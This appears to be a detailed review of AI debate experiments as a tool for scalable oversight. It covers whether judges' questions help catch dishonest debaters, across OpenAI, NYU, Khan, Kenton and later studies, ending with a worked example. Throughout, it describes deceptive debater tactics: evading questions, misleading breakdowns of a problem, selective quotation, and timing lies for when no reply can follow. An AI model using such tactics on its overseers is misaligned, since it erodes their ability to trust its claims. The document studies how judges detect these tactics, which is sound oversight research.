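An open-ended debate discourages lying more when the debaters think another round is likely. In Michael and colleagues' design, a debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final credence in its answer. Suppose the judge gives the dishonest debater's answer 30% credence, and the debater is considering the lie about the ship. If the debate ends before anyone replies, the judge's credence will rise to 50%, a gain of 0.74 in score. If the honest side gets to reply, the credence will fall to 10%, a loss of 1.58. With these invented figures, the lie raises the dishonest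 debater's expected score unless the debater thinks the judge is at least 32% likely to continue.

The debaters can also estimate that probability, because they see the judge's credence after every round and know the penalty. A judge is probably about to stop if its credence has climbed from 60% to 90% to 97%. It is also likely to stop if its credence hasn't moved for two rounds, since it has little reason to expect the next round to be different. In either case, the coming round is much like a known last round, and whoever speaks second in it has the best opportunity to lie.

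The judge's own incentives offset this only partly. If a lie lowers the judge's confidence from 90% to 50%, the judge is less certain, so it has more to gain from hearing the reply and will probably continue the debate. But another round will seem worthless to a judge whose confidence has risen from 50% to 97% because of a lie. Leaving the debate open-ended therefore protects least against the most convincing lies, unless the judge remembers that the other side hasn't answered yet.

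Michael and colleagues don't penalize the debaters for long debates. If they did, a debater who expected to lose would have a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by making a worse argument. The judge's penalty still gives debaters some reason to be concise, since a judge who learns little from a round is less likely to ask for another.

### Fixed length, agreement or the judge

Fixing the number of rounds makes debates easy to compare and prevents an impatient judge from stopping too early. But it gives simple and difficult questions the same amount of argument, and the debaters know in advance exactly when no one will be able to answer their claims.

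In pilot trials in late 2022, Michael and colleagues kept the judge silent and had the two debaters take turns until both agreed to stop. Some debates repeated the same arguments, because the debaters couldn't tell whether they had already refuted a point and could be baited into arguing it again. Others left the judge with a basic confusion that nobody addressed. Many ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how strong its case looked to someone who hadn't read the story. The pilot combined a silent judge with debaters who controlled when to stop, so its results don't separate the effects of the two. A judge who could speak might have cleared up the confusion even if the debaters had still decided when to stop.

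Ending the debate when both debaters agree to stop may also work badly. If the judge weighs evidence well, the dishonest debater should expect to lose ground as the debate continues, so it will usually be willing to stop. In practice, the honest debater then decides when the debate ends, and has to guess what the judge still doesn't understand. Publishing the judge's credence would remove much of the guesswork.

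A judge that decides when to stop can use its own sense of uncertainty, continuing when a point is still unclear. But it can't know what the debaters have yet to reveal, and finding out takes effort on its part. Other designs use an automatic test instead. In *AI safety via market making*, the exchange would ideally run until a model's prediction of the judge's final view stabilizes. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a statistical test of whether the debating models have converged.

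Ending the debate at random would keep the debaters unsure whether another round was coming, without depending on anyone's patience. If every round had a 50% chance of leading to another, the lie about the relief ship would never be worth telling under the figures above, however confident the judge had become. But random endings would also cut off some debates just before the reply that the judge needed to hear.

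## Early trials with and without judge participation

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and at New York University began with silent judges, got poor results, and then let judges speak to the debaters. Both groups made other changes at the same time, so their trials explain why designers let judges speak but don't measure how much this affected accuracy.

### OpenAI's trials in 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Barnes and colleagues report that the debaters at first took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read nothing and workers who had read a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect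 answer. The single-explanation condition is close to a static consultancy.

The team dropped this plan, partly because it worried that workers would rush through the task and partly because it suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters. It found better judges and let them talk to the debaters, but free-text debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Talking to the debaters may have helped somewhat, but the judges' ability changed at the same time, and Barnes and colleagues describe the outcome in words instead of accuracy figures.

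The main problem was that the honest debater couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw in the other side's argument. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or complain that it was too vague to answer. In one debate about melting ice, a debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then added a new question. This gave it more time and gave its opponent something else to deal with. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. The two sides often just restated their most compelling points.

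Dishonest debaters also gained control of how everyone approached the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way. They then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking that breakdown seemed to do worse than one who presented their own case. A judge's questions may not help much, because a judge who has accepted the misleading breakdown will probably ask about its parts and get true answers.

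These failures led the team to set a target that judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and that participants should feel dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. The team could check progress towards this target faster than it could run statistical comparisons against baselines. It concluded that its existing procedure would fall short and switched to structured rules, in which the debaters narrow the dispute round by round and cross-examine copies of each other while the judge stays silent. OpenAI's researchers had introduced and dropped judge participation within about six months.

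Beth Barnes explained part of the reasoning in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue. Judges who chose the topic would "just be guessing every time", whereas the debaters know which mistake is real.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a later version of the rules that uses the debaters' knowledge of where the flaw is. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the topic of the next round. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times and make up the loss by winning, while a dishonest debater who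 keeps challenging a sound argument loses points each time and never finds a flaw. The debaters' willingness to give up points therefore settles both the direction and the length of the debate without the judge's help.

Barnes's argument is convincing about locating a mistake, but it applies less well to a judge's own confusion, which the judge may recognise when the debaters don't.

The structured rules did not solve the problem of arguments so long that the honest debater can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano thought someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, though Barnes told Filan that the team based this on looking over examples, not on an experiment.

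Judge quality remained a problem throughout. Barnes and Christiano recruited judges through Positly, an online platform for finding research participants, but many seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers introduced a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement excluded judges who might have solved the debated problems unaided.

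### One and two turns before a silent judge

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the New York University group worked with stories instead of physics. Fourteen freelance writers read stories from a draft of the QuALITY dataset and argued for either the correct answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The two arguments about each question were independent, so neither responded to the other.

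The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds with the material for each question. Unlike the judge in a hidden-passage task, they could look at the story. Most of the stories were about 5,000 words long, so judges could skim or search them but didn't have time to read them in full. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the quotations, the researchers gave judges the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments.

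About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time when they saw only the story, 73.3% when they also saw the quotations, and 71.7% when they saw the arguments as well. The remaining questions showed the same pattern, and adding the arguments to the story and quotations lowered accuracy by between three and five percentage points. Good quotations helped judges, but Parrish and colleagues detected no further benefit from the arguments built on them.

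The short time limit doesn't seem to explain this. Pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and most judges in the main experiment answered before time ran out. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Judges also tended to favour longer arguments, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

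Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need arguments that answer each other. Their second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this by having professional writers rebut the existing arguments. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers for a pilot and keeping the 16 who did best. These judges could again consult the story, and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain if unsure.

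At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure. Judges who saw the story and quotations without arguments were right 74.8% of the time, both after the openings and after the rebuttals. Judges who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the openings and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The researchers then raised the threshold for abstaining to 75%. Abstentions rose, and after the rebuttals judges gave 4.9 correct answers for every wrong one whether or not they had seen the arguments. None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

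The writers had mostly followed the researchers' instructions. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of rebuttals supporting a correct answer clearly responded to the opposing argument, as did 85% of those supporting a wrong one. But nobody replied to the rebuttals, so a writer could make a misleading claim in one without expecting anyone to expose it.

Questions from the judges might have cleared up whatever the arguments left confusing, but neither study tested this because the judges could not ask any. The studies do show that a few hundred characters of argument add little for a judge who has the quotations and can skim the source.

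### The New York University study of 2023

Michael and colleagues, who included two of the researchers behind the two-turn study, no longer let the judge read the story. In their pilots, the judge still stayed silent, and the debate ended when both debaters agreed to stop. This often left judges confused and cut debates short, so the researchers let the judge speak after every round and decide when to end the debate.

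The researchers also changed other parts of the design after the pilots. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so that neither could frame the question first and the dishonest debater had to commit to an account before seeing the honest debater's. Later speeches came in sequence, which made the debate easier to follow. The pilots were meant to find a workable format, and they don't show how much any single change improved accuracy.

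For the main study, 19 people served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story. The participants learned the correct answer after each session, and the group later met to discuss debates that had gone wrong, so the judges had many chances to improve.

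The researchers collected 413 sessions in four settings. The judge was always a person, and the experts were either people or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The judge could always ask questions after each round and chose when to end the session.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
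| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (*p* = 0.04), even though the average debate revealed 3.5% of the story and the average consultancy 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes claims more believable, because a claim the opponent fails to refute is probably sound even without a supporting quotation. The best possible accuracy was probably closer to 92.5% than 100%, because the debaters thought some official answers were debatable or wrong.

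The evidence for the ten-point gap is fairly weak. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The researchers developed consultancy only in June, after months of human debates, so the mix of participants differed between the two settings and the judges had more practice with debate. Judges also varied a great deal in skill, and the best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time. The gap remained just significant (*p* = 0.0487) when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, but that adjustment can't fully remove the effect of practice.

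There was no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. When it argued for the correct answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so these results are a poor guide to debates between current models.

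### What else changed between 2022 and 2023

Silent judges gained nothing from debate in 2022, while judges who could speak did well in 2023. The improvement can't be credited to judges speaking, because the studies differed in almost every respect that could affect accuracy.

| | One-turn study, 2022 | Two-turn study, 2022 | Main study, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Whole story for 90 seconds | Whole story for up to five minutes per judgement | Only what the experts quoted, without a time limit |
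| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters, or GPT-4 |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Open-ended |
| Judge's role | Reads and answers | Reads and answers | Asks questions and decides when to stop |
| Comparison | The same material without arguments | The same material without arguments | An interactive consultancy |

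Michael and colleagues list three likely reasons for the different results: the judge could take part, the debates were open-ended, and the judge couldn't see the story. All three would tend to make debate look better. An open-ended debate gives each side a chance to answer the other's claims, and a judge who can't skim the story has to pay attention to the debaters. More skilled debaters probably also helped. The questions changed too, because the 2023 study kept only those that all the careful readers had agreed on and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Some questions in the earlier studies asked for a general interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and Parrish and colleagues thought both answers to these could be defended.

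The comparisons also measured different things. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations. The 2023 study couldn't test this because it had no setting in which the judge saw quotations without arguments. It tested whether two opposing experts are better than one. One of the researchers said in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that consultancy was a new baseline for this purpose. In the same experiment, judges could have done better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than with quotations alone.

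The 2023 study also can't show the effect of judge participation, because every judge in it could ask questions and decide when to stop. The gap between 84% and 74% reflects the presence of an opponent under those conditions. Preventing judges from asking questions in both settings would have widened the gap if questions matter more in consultancy, as the redundancy argument predicts, and narrowed it if they matter more in debate.

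More recent work shows that silent judges can benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a finished debate about it, and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written the debates, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), although the judges could not question either side. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 studies, because these judges had no source text to skim and the debaters were far more capable than GPT-4 in 2023. But it means that the judge's silence alone can't explain why those earlier debates failed to help.

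Carro and colleagues describe the contrast between the 2022 and 2023 results in terms of debate length and who had access to the text, and don't mention the judge's questions. That explanation is at least as plausible as one that credits the judge's participation. Deciding between them would require debates with the same questions, debaters and length, varying only the judge's freedom to speak. Khan and colleagues came close to running that experiment in 2024.

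## Controlled comparisons of questioning and silent judges

Khan and colleagues ran their main comparison in December 2023 and January 2024. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for exactly three rounds, answering questions about a passage that the human judge could not see. In the static version, the judge only read the finished transcript, while in the interactive version the judge could also write to either debater after the first and second rounds. Judges were right 88% of the time in both versions.

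Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can speak can steer the debate towards whatever the judge is least sure about. Later studies by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues both cited the result when leaving judges' questions out of their debates. How strong this evidence is depends on how precisely the experiment measured accuracy and on what else differed between the two versions.

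### The test with human judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people, trained them for a week and kept 21 whose answers tended to agree with the group's and who explained their verdicts well. Picking the most accurate people would have required an answer key, which a real supervisor of advanced models wouldn't have. Each judge then received 47 questions, divided among static debate, interactive debate, static consultancy and interactive consultancy.

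Each judge saw a given question in only one setting, because having judged a story once would affect how they judged it again. Khan and colleagues rotated the assignments, so one judge might get a question as a static debate while another got it as an interactive one. Every question appeared about equally often in each setting, and every judge worked in all four settings. The software generated a new transcript for each judgement, so two judges with the same question and setting read different debates. The test produced 953 judgements.

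Both versions of debate used the same judges, questions, debating model and number of rounds, which removed most of the differences that made the New York University studies hard to compare.

The debaters' instructions did differ, however. The interactive prompt offered debaters credit for satisfying the judge with evidence, and instructed them to heed the judge's questions while remembering that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The static debaters' prompt had no such line. Both sides of an interactive debate received it, but permission to be less than honest probably helps the side defending a wrong answer more. If so, the prompt may have offset some of the benefit of the judge's questions.

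### How large a benefit could have gone unnoticed

The 953 judgements were spread almost evenly over the four settings, so each version of debate had about 238. If the judgements are independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from six percentage points in favour of silence to six in favour of questions.

Six points is half of the silent judges' 12% error rate, so the result is compatible with questions either halving the judges' errors or increasing them by half. Questions would have had to raise accuracy from 88% to about 95% to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant improvement.

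The judgements weren't independent, because each question came up about five times in each setting and each judge ruled about 11 times in each. But hard questions and careless judges lower accuracy in both versions, so their effects largely cancel when we subtract one version's accuracy from the other's.

Variation in how much questioning helps doesn't cancel. The answer may depend on a single line in some stories, which a judge can ask for, and some judges may ask better questions. Suppose this creates a correlation of 0.1 between judgements of the same question in the same setting, and of 0.05 between judgements by the same person in the same setting. These illustrative figures would widen the interval to about eight points either way, and a benefit of eight points would prevent two-thirds of the errors.

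The same experiment was large enough to detect the benefit of an opponent, since judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. It was too small to reliably detect an effect of questions half that size. Raising judges' accuracy from 88% to 91% would be useful in practice, but a test with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would need about 1,600 judgements of each version, nearly seven times as many as this experiment had.

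Khan and colleagues had also collected 2,362 judgements in seven earlier batches, and the pooled results are similar to those of the main test. But the extra judgements add little to this comparison. Five of the batches, with 1,554 judgements, included only static settings, and another included only interactive ones. The one batch with both used an earlier version of GPT-4 and, unlike the main test, didn't involve selecting the most persuasive of several draft arguments.

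### Who questions the consultant

The two versions of consultancy differ in another way, because someone questioned the consultant in both.

| Setting | Who asked questions | Who ruled |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | The person who ruled | A person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | The person who ruled | A person |

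Comparing the two consultancies therefore tests whether it matters who asks the questions. It doesn't test the effect of having no questions at all, where the loss should be greatest if the redundancy argument is right.

Debate beat consultancy by a wider margin in the static settings (*p* = 0.001) than in the interactive ones (*p* = 0.048). If Khan and colleagues used an ordinary comparison of proportions, those *p*-values correspond to gaps of roughly 11 and 7 percentage points. Debate accuracy was the same in both settings, so consultancy judges probably did about 4 points better when they asked their own questions than when they read GPT-4-Turbo's. That would make sense, because only judges know their own doubts. But the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points either way, and Khan and colleagues found no significant differences between static and interactive settings.

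Reading someone else's questions can also influence a judge. Khan and colleagues had models judge the transcripts from the human trials, and the models' confidence matched their accuracy better in the interactive debates. The researchers attributed this to the models reading the human judges' messages. When they used transcripts from Michael and colleagues to train a model judge, they deleted the human judge's last message, because judges often wrote there which way they were leaning. A question can reveal the asker's opinion, so a transcript with questions may help a second judge even if the answers were useless.

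### Model judges did slightly worse

Khan and colleagues repeated the debate comparison on 400 questions with language models in place of the human judges. Interacting with the debaters didn't help any of the model judges, and Khan and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy.

GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in every interactive debate, even when a weaker model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the verdict. GPT-4-Turbo was therefore the only judge that asked its own questions. For the weaker judges, the experiment tested whether it helps to read a stronger model's questions and the debaters' replies.

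The prompt also required GPT-4-Turbo to question each debater every time, whether or not a question was needed, while human judges could choose to say nothing. The prompt suggested asking about whatever looked most suspicious, probing flawed reasoning and pointing out quotations that the software hadn't verified. Compulsory questions could lower accuracy partly because a debater who must answer a pointless question within 150 words has less room for evidence.

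The agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than it looks because they all read the same transcripts. An unlucky batch of interactive debates would have lowered every judge's score. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates with about 76% accuracy, and at that level, with 400 questions, chance could produce a difference of about six points between two separately generated sets of debates. The results show no benefit from model-written questions, but they don't establish that such questions do harm.

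### Model judges after 2024

Kenton and colleagues ran a much broader study later in 2024, with nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, programming, logic and images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. The judges could question a consultant but could only read the debates.

The study therefore can't show whether questions improve debate, but it does show that, for these models, hearing an opponent helped judges more than being able to ask questions. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task, even though only the consultancy judges could ask questions.

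A second result is a closer test of questioning. Kenton and colleagues cut both procedures from three rounds to one and found no significant change in accuracy. In one-round consultancy, the consultant speaks once and never has to answer a question, while the full version adds two more speeches and lets the judge demand specific evidence. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that model judges of consultancy became more accurate with more rounds.

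Questions also did little to expose consultants who were sincerely wrong. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at sessions in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about as likely to accept that answer when it was wrong as when it was right, although they could question the consultant throughout.

Elasky and colleagues ran the only test with a newer model. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, they let the judge ask questions and found no significant effect on accuracy. They mention this in one sentence of their methods, while describing a consultancy in which the model defends its own solution. The result may therefore apply more to questioning one expert than to questioning two debaters. Preliminary runs can also be too small to detect a moderate effect.

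Questions were also unlikely to help much on their tasks, because nothing is hidden from the judge. A question can help only through the speech that answers it, and in the pairs of models where debate helped, verdicts were almost the same whether or not the judge read any speeches after the opening ones. A null result was therefore likely on these tasks, even if questions are useful when the judge lacks information.

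### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Two more recent studies used human judges, but neither compared questioning judges with silent ones in debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The claims came from an existing dataset, and experts had checked each one against scientific journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, debated each claim for three rounds. In each round, the judge could question either debater after both had spoken. In consultancy, the judge could also question the consultant.

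Judges answered before and after each session. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the final ten-point gap reflects the presence of an opponent and doesn't measure the effect of questioning.

One part of the data shows that being free to question a consultant can give judges little protection against being misled. In 140 of the consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Having a debater argue the other side seems to have protected judges better. Depending on judges' initial confidence, 12% to 20% of initially correct answers turned wrong in debate, compared with 27% to 41% across all the consultancies.

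Carro and colleagues let the consultancy judges ask questions but not the debate judges, as Kenton and colleagues had done with models. The 92 people who read a finished debate improved their accuracy by 16 points, to 57.6%. The 80 people who could question a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The final scores differ by nine points, with a margin of about 15 points either way, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that silent debate beats interactive consultancy. It is another case where people asked questions and became no more accurate.

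Accuracy rose 16 points with silent judges and seven points with questioning judges, but the studies differ too much to attribute the gap to silence. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger debater than GPT-4o, and their topics were obscure technologies instead of a pandemic that everyone had lived through. Their judges also started 22 points lower, which left more errors to correct.

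| Study | Could the judge question the debaters? | Could the judge question the consultant? | What the main comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | In one of two versions | In one of two versions; GPT-4-Turbo asked in the other | Questions in debate; who asks in consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes | An opponent against questions |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | An opponent, with questions in both |
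| Carro and colleagues | No | Yes | An opponent against questions |
| Elasky and colleagues, main study | No | No | A critic, with questions in neither |

### Why questions may have added nothing

The evidence that questions don't improve debate is limited to one experiment with people, its counterpart with models, and a preliminary check. Questions may have given the human judges a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. Several other explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations about whether questions would help elsewhere.

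**High starting accuracy.** The human judges were already right 88% of the time, which may have made any benefit from questioning harder to detect. They still had some room to improve. Khan and colleagues had between four and eight judgements of each question in each setting, and adding up the judges' confidence in each answer raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. Most errors were therefore avoidable, at least by someone who could draw on several debates about the same question. The model judges had more room to improve, so high starting accuracy doesn't explain why they gained nothing. GPT-4-Turbo was right about 76% of the time when judging debates and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story.

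Questions would be redundant in debate if the honest debater already had every reason to supply what the judge needed, and the human result fits this explanation well. The explanation also predicts that questions should matter in consultancy, where there is no opponent to make them redundant. None of these studies tested that with people, but the model judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did no detectably worse in consultancy without questions. Redundancy can't explain that result, so something must have been wrong with the questions or with how the judges used the answers.

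Khan and colleagues' judges may have asked poor questions because they had little opportunity to learn how to ask revealing ones about a story they hadn't read. Each judged about six interactive debates during training, on easier questions about magazine articles, and learned the correct answer after each one. After training they received no feedback, so they couldn't find out which of their questions had led them to a right or wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the answer after every session. Practice with feedback might make judges' questions more useful, but no experiment has tested this.

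A good question also doesn't help a judge who doesn't check the answer. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges worked through the problem themselves or just summarised what they had been told. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. More answers would probably have given that judge more to summarise.

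Judges may have had too few chances to ask questions. With two messages, a judge can ask one question and follow up once if the reply is evasive. Khan and colleagues surveyed judges during the pilot batches, and 44% of the 16 who responded said more than three rounds would be useful. But Michael and colleagues' judges could continue for as long as they liked, and they ended human debates after 2.7 rounds on average. The limit in Khan and colleagues' experiment was thus close to what Michael and colleagues' judges chose, though those judges often stopped too soon.

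In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges erred most often because the honest debater chose poor quotations. This should have made questions more valuable, because a judge could have asked for the evidence the debater had overlooked. Poor quotations would make questions worthless only if GPT-4-Turbo couldn't find the right passage even when asked. A stronger debater would be more likely to find the passage on request, but also more likely to quote it unprompted. Better models could therefore make questions more or less valuable, and we can't tell which from the 2024 results.

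The model judges had plenty of room to improve but gained nothing from questioning, even without an opposing debater. The most likely explanation seems to be that they asked poor questions or used the answers poorly. For the human judges, it is plausible that questioning was redundant, but also that it had a real benefit of a few points.

### Jurors who question witnesses

Jurors in American trials are the closest real-world counterpart to a static judge, because they traditionally listen in silence while opposing lawyers question the witnesses. The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested what happens when jurors can ask questions too, in a Wisconsin field experiment published in 1988 and a national one published in 1994. The national experiment covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in 33 states.

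Heuer and Penrod randomly assigned real trials to allow or forbid questions from jurors, and separately varied whether jurors could take notes. Jurors submitted their questions to the judge in writing. The lawyers could object, and the judge then put any permitted questions to the witness. Afterwards, jurors, lawyers and judges filled in questionnaires about the trial.

Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed about the evidence. Heuer and Penrod found no clear evidence that the questions helped uncover the truth, and they didn't find the disruption that opponents of the practice had feared.

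These trials have an advantage over the AI experiments, since the cases were real and the jurors' verdicts had serious consequences. But a real trial has no known correct verdict to check against, so Heuer and Penrod couldn't measure whether questions made verdicts more accurate. Jurors also question witnesses, who must answer under oath, whereas a judge in an AI debate questions the advocates. The lawyers and the trial judge screen the jurors' questions, and the jurors discuss the case before they decide.

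The jurors' feeling of being better informed is not a good measure of their accuracy. Carro and colleagues could measure both, and found that people who questioned a consultant became more confident, from 57% to 73% on average, while their accuracy did not change.

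## What judges ask and how dishonest sides answer

The best evidence of what judges asked and how debaters replied comes from the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published with their 2023 study. Twenty of these are a random sample, five from each setting, and the researchers picked eight others to illustrate particular successes and failures. They also published notes from the participants' feedback sessions. The notes deal mostly with consultancy and GPT-4, because by the time of those sessions the participants had plenty of practice with human debates. The notes contain useful advice from experienced participants, but nobody has tested the tactics individually.

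### What a reply can reveal

A question helps the judge if honest and dishonest speakers tend to answer it differently. Suppose a judge who thinks a consultant's answer is 50% likely to be right asks the consultant for evidence supporting the other answer. If 70% of honest consultants and 60% of dishonest ones would say there is none, that reply should raise the judge's credence only to 54%. Now suppose the judge instead asks for the missing sentence between two quotations, and 90% of honest consultants would supply it but only 30% of dishonest ones. The judge's credence should rise to 75% if the consultant supplies the sentence and fall to 12.5% otherwise. These figures are invented, and they ignore what the missing sentence says, which may be enough to show which answer is right.

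A judge can check a quotation by asking for the text around it. An honest speaker usually loses nothing by extending the quotation, but a dishonest speaker who stopped just before an awkward line has to reveal that line or offer something else. The feedback notes recommend this request, but warn that asking a consultant for the other side's evidence might not work.

The judge can make the request stricter by naming a range of text. In a consultancy about a story called "The Soul Eaters", for example, the judge asked what came between two quoted sentences, and the honest consultant replied that there was only a full stop. The software numbers the position of every marked quotation in the story, so a speaker who skips part of a range leaves a visible gap. The quotation limit legitimately explains some gaps, but the judge can ask again in the next round. Another tactic suggested in the notes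 is to pick random passages from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't covered and ask the consultant to explain them.

A judge can also write out how the other answer might be true and ask the debater to respond. An honest debater can look for text that contradicts this account, while a dishonest one has to attack an account that may be largely correct, and will probably have to distort something to do it. According to the notes, both kinds of debater search harder for evidence when the judge does this, which creates more chances to catch a lie. The tactic works less well if the judge gets details of the account wrong, because a dishonest debater can then refute those details and ignore the rest.

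Participants also learned to ask for evidence against the other answer instead of evidence for it. A consultant can easily say that the story contains no support for the other answer, but to give evidence against it, they have to find something in the story that contradicts it. This request is unfair to an honest speaker when the correct answer is that the story leaves the question open. In one session, GPT-4 correctly argued that readers never find out why a murderer was hunting the hero. The judge asked for evidence that the murderer was not a business rival, and GPT-4 could only reply that there was no such rivalry in the story. The judge gave the business rival answer a 99% probability, partly because GPT-4 had never disproved it.

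Finally, a judge can place a burden of proof on one side. In a debate about who owned an asteroid, the honest debater quoted a character saying that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater replied that the character was lying and that her grandfather had bought the asteroid. The judge asked for evidence of both claims. The dishonest debater established neither in the next speech, and the judge's credence in the correct answer rose from 91% to 99%. A debater's failure to provide evidence is informative only if the story would probably contain that evidence if the claim were true, and a judge who hasn't read the story can easily misjudge whether it would.

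### "The Cool War" with two debaters

Michael and colleagues published sessions on one question in all four of their settings, choosing a case in which human debate led to the right answer and human consultancy did not. The story, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy called Pashkov who sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. The question is why he does so. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the incorrect one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

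The judge began at 50%. In the opening round, the honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested and a cache of small arms found, along with the Cubans' complaint that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

The judge's credence in the correct answer fell to 30%. The judge explained that the honest debater hadn't mentioned arms, which was a misreading. The judge asked the honest debater what an ambulance in its account had to do with Pashkov's plan, and whether Pashkov was the fat little Russian. The judge asked the dishonest debater whether it accepted the honest debater's account, and requested the whole passage around the dishonest debater's quotation by position number.

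In the second round, the honest debater pointed out that its quotation did mention small arms. It explained that Pashkov needed the ambulance to switch places with an American colonel in a hospital, and it quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The dishonest debater called the ambulance irrelevant and appealed to the alliance between Russia and Cuba. It quoted the arms sale's friendly ending but not the passage the judge had asked for.

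The judge admitted the misreading and moved to 60%. The judge then repeated the request for the passage and asked the honest debater to show how Pashkov had framed the Cubans and to give its account of the disputed conversation. The judge added that the honest debater would win if Pashkov was trying to frame the Cubans in that conversation.

The honest debater replied that the conversation took place before the frame-up. It quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and a later report that someone had found the invoice in the car. The dishonest debater then supplied part of the requested passage, in which Pashkov slips an invoice into his pocket during the sale, which supported the honest side's account. The judge ended the debate at 99%, noting that the honest side's evidence came later in the story and that the other side hadn't contested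 it.

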